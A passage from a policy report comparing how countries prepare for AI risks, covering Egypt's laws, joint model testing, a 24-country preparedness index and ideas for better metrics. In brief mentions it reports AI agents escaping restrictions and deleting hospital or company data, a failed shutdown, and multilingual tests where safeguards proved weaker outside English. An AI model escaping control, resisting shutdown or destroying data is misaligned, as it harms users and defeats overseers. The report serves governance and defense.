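Some strategies cover misuse much less. In *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, Bendob (2026) studied eleven countries, including Egypt, and found that most strategies refer to ethical principles but that enforcement and oversight are underdeveloped. Egypt's strategy for 2025 to 2030 is organised around six themes: governance, technology, data, infrastructure, the business environment and skills. None is specifically about attacks or emergencies.

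Egyptian criminal law covers part of the gap. A 2018 cybercrime law punishes people who break into computer systems, whether or not they use AI. It also sets a prison term of two to five years for anyone who uses software to link another person's data to indecent content or to present it in a way that damages that person's honour. This provision predates the recent wave of image generators, but it could plainly apply to someone who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague.

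Filling the gap with broad, vague offences can threaten the people those offences are supposed to protect. Another article of the same law punishes violations of "family values", and prosecutors have used it against young women for videos they posted on TikTok.

Criminal law also works only after a crime, and only if the police can find and arrest the offender. It does not require anyone to test a model, keep a hospital running during an attack or report that an AI agent has escaped its restrictions. If Egypt wants those protections, it will need rules for essential services and an agency with the staff to enforce them.

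### What can these countries do alone?

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys. Canada's federal departments must assess the likely impact of an automated decision system before they use it, and systems with the greatest impact also need outside review and a human decision-maker. Canada also keeps a list of approved AI suppliers. These rules protect people who apply for benefits and give companies a reason to explain their products, but they do not affect criminals who use other models.

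Procurement can also reduce dependence on one supplier. Japan is giving 180,000 government employees access to a shared AI service and wants it to work with different models. Officials could then switch models if an American company withdrew its model or an attack disabled it. The Cabinet Office calls the wider aim "AI Sovereignty", which also includes developing Japanese models. A domestic model would help a ministry keep working, but it would not stop a fraudster from using a better foreign one.

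Protecting essential services depends even less on foreign companies. Any government can require a water company to keep manual controls, install patches and practise working without its computers. Governments can also plan for emergencies without access to the AI model. They can decide now who would disconnect a faulty agent from a hospital's systems, and keep a list of people to call at each major developer.

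These are probably the best first investments for a country with little influence over developers, because they help against attacks that use any model, including open-weight models, for which there is no longer a supplier to negotiate with. They still require money and skilled staff, which a poorer country may not be able to spare. Free tools and training from a richer partner could help such a country more than another AI law.

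### What do they need partners for?

No importing country can rely on its own law to find out what a frontier model can do before its release. Even if Japan's bill becomes law, officials would need the developer's help to run a serious test. Smaller countries also lack the specialists to test every new model for cyber, biological and control risks, so sharing the work makes sense.

Countries cooperate on testing AI models mainly through an international network of government testing bodies, which started in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, as well as the United States, Britain and the EU, but not India. In a joint test, several institutes agree on the questions and scoring, run the tests separately and compare results. If two institutes get different answers from the same model, they can work out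 whether the model or the method is responsible.

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. The second covered ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Smaller countries can contribute language skills that the largest testing bodies lack. A model might refuse to help with a scam in English but write a convincing message to a pensioner in Malay, which a tester in London could easily miss. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks.

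The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the testers did not need a developer's permission. The exercises are good evidence that countries can develop shared methods, but they don't show that members of the network can get access to an unreleased model. Unless British officials privately shared their results on GPT-6.2 Astra, Japan and Canada had to wait until after the launch to assess it. Japan's basic plan describes the network as a place to exchange views with the American and British bodies on testing and standards, which is a much smaller commitment than shared access.

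Anthropic's Japanese branch has suggested that every country should accept the same model evaluation and report. This would save developers from repeating work, and could give a small country a report it would never have obtained alone. But any mistakes in the report would then affect every government that relied on it. It would be better for countries to share the main evaluation and each add tests for their own languages and essential services.

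Countries also need partners to warn them about incidents. In November 2026, Canada and five other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France that month but did not sign the final document either, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026).

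Countries that import AI models would have more influence if they made demands together. A developer might skip a launch in Singapore to avoid an extra test, but it would be much less willing to lose Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and Canada at once. These countries could require developers to give a shared testing team two weeks' access before a model goes on sale in any of their markets, and to warn them within 72 hours if an agent interferes with systems in one of them. They would still have to persuade the US government not to treat the requirements as a trade barrier, and the requirements wouldn't cover a model that a company never sells abroad.

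## What do cross-country comparisons show?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI, based on the arrangements they had in place by 31 August 2026. They include the United States, Britain, China and all seven countries discussed in the previous section. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and this is the first report in a planned annual series.

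The assessment has six dimensions:

- laws, standards and the bodies that oversee AI
- safety research and the testing of models
- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks on companies
- watching for risks and handling incidents
- who is responsible for what, including rules on agents and open models
- cooperation with other countries, training and public participation

These contain 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers answered the questions from public sources, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists. For each indicator, they placed each country in one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The report calls the top two tiers "relatively stable arrangements". It does not combine the tiers into a score or ranking for each country.

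The numbers of countries in the table are approximate because they come from rounded shares.

| Indicator | Share in tiers S and A | Countries out of 24 | What a country needs for Tier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | About two-thirds | About 16 | A body responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, and either regular reports or public warnings |
| Incident response and review | About 40% | About 10 | An emergency plan that covers AI; coordination, review or recovery arrangements; and an exercise or a real response |
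| Red teaming and safety auditing | Under 40% | 9 at most | Published tests of whole systems or agents, plus either published red-team results or both official guidance and pre-release assessment |
| Rules for AI agents | About a third | About 8 | Official requirements for agents that limit permissions or demand human oversight, and a regulator's warning or action over a specific agent |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or a joint warning |
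| Incident reporting | About a quarter | About 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of at least one incident |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth | About 5 | Approval or safety requirements, arrangements for stopping a system, and at least one actual restriction |

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Countries do best at setting up institutions and writing rules. About 16 reach the top two tiers for developing and updating AI standards, and more than half do so for laws and policies and for coordination between agencies. They do much worse at finding out about incidents. About 16 countries monitor risks well, but only about six have a working system for reporting incidents, so at least ten or so monitor risks well without such a system. Such a government may know from published research that AI agents sometimes delete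 a company's data, but never hear that one has done so at a local hospital.

### How a country reaches the top two tiers

A country that passes a law requiring companies to report AI incidents, and opens a website where they can do it, is in Tier B for incident reporting. It moves up to Tier A when officials publish a record of receiving or handling at least one specific incident since 2024. For Tier S, it also needs formal arrangements for passing the information on, and it must either include near misses in its reporting rules or have responded officially to an incident listed in a public database.

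A country can therefore reach Tier S without collecting reports of near misses, even though the indicator's full name includes them. So the figure of about six countries does not measure how many governments would learn about an event like OpenAI's failed shutdown in September.

The tiers are also harder to reach on some indicators than on others. For risk monitoring, a government can reach Tier A by assigning the job to a body and publishing documents. For controls on deployment, it must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strict powers that it has never needed to use can't reach Tier A. This difference probably explains part of the large gap between the two results.

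One restriction is enough to meet the condition, and it can come from a data-protection, consumer or competition authority. For example, a privacy regulator's decision to block a chatbot for collecting children's data would count, even if nobody had tested the chatbot for dangerous abilities.

### How reliable are the figures?

The writing group came from the conference and three Chinese institutions (Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of the programme's three leaders. Outside contributors included the French group SaferAI and the companies Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. China is one of the countries assessed, and some of these companies have to follow its rules.

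This is a reason to check the results rather than dismiss them. The appendix gives the conditions for every tier, so a critic can look up the laws and dispute a particular answer. The index also doesn't rank countries, so there is less to gain from favouring one. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes another Chinese index published in July that does rank countries and places China second.

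Because the conditions are fixed, researchers mainly have to judge whether the evidence meets them. For example, China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents among many dangers. One researcher might accept this as an emergency plan that covers AI, while another might want to see a procedure for handling them. The writing group says researchers reviewed the evidence but does not report how often two people working separately reached the same answer.

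Relying on public documents creates a larger problem, because a government that publishes a great deal can look better prepared than one that does more in secret. The writing group accepts that a "no" means only that researchers found no evidence. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so a busy reporting office there could look the same as an idle one. It would be just as hard to give the United States credit for its classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

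Countries also get some credit for what companies do. A country can meet the condition on red-team results if a developer based there publishes them, even if no official has tested a model. Counting companies' work is reasonable when assessing a whole country's readiness, but it makes the result a poor measure of the government's own ability.

The sample does not represent the world. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income. The average for the other three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, is a poor guide to any one of them. The researchers considered the availability of public information when choosing countries, so those that publish little, and probably have less in place, were less likely to be included. EU law also counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one new regulation can improve the results of an eighth of the sample. The researchers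 warn against applying the findings to other countries.

The assessment is better than a count of laws because it records some actual activity, but it doesn't test how effective that activity was. Two countries could meet the same condition by each holding one emergency exercise, even if officials in one shut down a faulty agent within ten minutes and officials in the other couldn't find the supplier's contact details.

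The assessment came out in November, but its earlier cut-off date means it leaves out China's newest safety framework, the White House accord, Britain's October package and the new American policy on DNA screening. It is most useful as a baseline for later editions.

### A wider index

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries, including many that the 24-country assessment leaves out. Its researchers looked for official frameworks on each of 17 topics and then for evidence that governments had carried them out. They found such evidence in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% of cases in developing countries. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025, so they are about a year older than those in the 24-country assessment.

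The shortfall is similar for deliberate harm. Only 49 countries had a framework on the use of AI for misinformation and violence, and the governments of 29 of them had also taken some action, which could be modest. The Gambia, one of the stronger performers among developing countries, has a policy to protect children and vulnerable people online, and in January 2025 it began a national campaign against false information. A campaign like this is evidence that the government acted, but it doesn't show that fewer people were deceived.

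The index also covers misuse of AI by governments themselves, which national AI strategies seldom mention. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 countries that the state had used AI in ways that seriously threatened human rights or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as identifying people in public by their faces. The index deducts points for this, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country with serious violations can still score fairly well, so a high score for written safeguards does not guarantee that people are protected from their own government's use of AI.

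### Scoring the text of strategies

Other comparisons examine only what governments write. In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest national AI strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped the countries whose strategies had similar priorities.

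The groups differed from the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. China was in a group with India, Japan and Singapore because their strategies all stressed the economy and public services without a strong emphasis on ethics and regulation. Germany was with Saudi Arabia and South Korea, and the United States was with Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh.

This is useful evidence that alliances are a poor guide to what a strategy contains. The comparison doesn't measure preparedness, because security, misuse and emergencies are not among its eight themes. A strategy with a long chapter on AI-designed pathogens could get the same scores as one that never mentions them.

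Scores for themes can also fail to show what a government wants to do about them. The American strategy belongs to a group labelled "Growth-oriented (Climate + Data)", although the White House's plan recommends removing climate change from NIST's risk framework. The label describes the whole group, but a reader who saw only the label could easily misunderstand American policy.

The choice of document also affects the result. Antoine and Chalmers used the White House's 2025 plan, but note that using the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a method for eight jurisdictions that scores all of a government's laws, guidance and strategies together. This would catch a risk that a country's strategy omits but one of its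 laws covers. They acknowledge that their method still measures only what a policy provides on paper.

An older study shows how misleading a strategy can be on its own. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Brookings Institution, 2023), Denford, Dawson and Desouza rated 34 strategies on six attributes, and gave the United States high ratings on all six and Canada low ratings on all six. They also wrote that China was "devoting very little energy" to limiting the possible harms of AI. But China's internet regulator had published binding rules on generative AI five months before the study came out, and Canada had its voluntary code for developers by then. They did warn that a complete plan, like a complete restaurant menu, is not necessarily good.

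Software can now score far more documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts, mostly American, by the risks they cover. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which draws on the results, explains that a document has "good coverage" of a risk if it refers to it clearly and specifically over several sentences. A document could meet that standard by describing deepfake fraud in detail without committing anyone to act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to score documents too highly when they use governance language.

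Text scoring can't show whether a government has carried out its strategy, but it is still a good way to find which risks the strategy leaves out, how priorities change between versions, and where a researcher should look more closely. Researchers can also use it to check whether a plan is consistent, as *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) does by comparing governments' aims with their foresight methods and the policies they choose.

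### What should a better comparison record?

A comparison of preparedness should record what happened when people used the arrangements. Governments could publish figures on emergency exercises, incident reports, response times and the effects of safety tests. National audit offices could check the figures based on secret files.

What went wrong in a country's exercises, and whether anybody fixed it, matters more than how many it held. AI exercises could follow the model of Polaris II, which the World Health Organization ran in April 2026. Several countries practised sharing information and sending staff during an imaginary epidemic. An AI version might simulate an agent wiping appointment records at hospitals in three countries. If British officials couldn't reach the agent's supplier on a Sunday, the next exercise should test whether they now can.

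Incident reports are harder to compare, because a high number can mean that many things went wrong or that companies report problems honestly. It would help to publish how serious the incidents were and how many led to a warning or repair. Countries would also need to count the same things. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format for AI incident reports in February 2025, which governments can adapt to their own rules. California could publish yearly totals in such a format without revealing any company's secrets.

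Response time needs more than one measure. A company that takes three months to notice a breach and then reports it within a day has met a 24-hour deadline, but its customers have been exposed for three months. A useful record would give the time from the start of the incident to its discovery, from discovery to the report, and from the report to when someone stopped the harm. The EU could begin with a simpler figure, the share of reports that arrive within the deadlines in its Code of Practice.

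The effect of safety tests is the hardest to measure. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but it might have done so anyway. To help measure the effect, a tester could record its recommendations before the developer decides on the release, and later publish which ones the developer followed and whether the launch date changed. A year with no changes could mean that the models were safe, the tests were too easy or the developers ignored the results. The recorded recommendations would help readers tell which.
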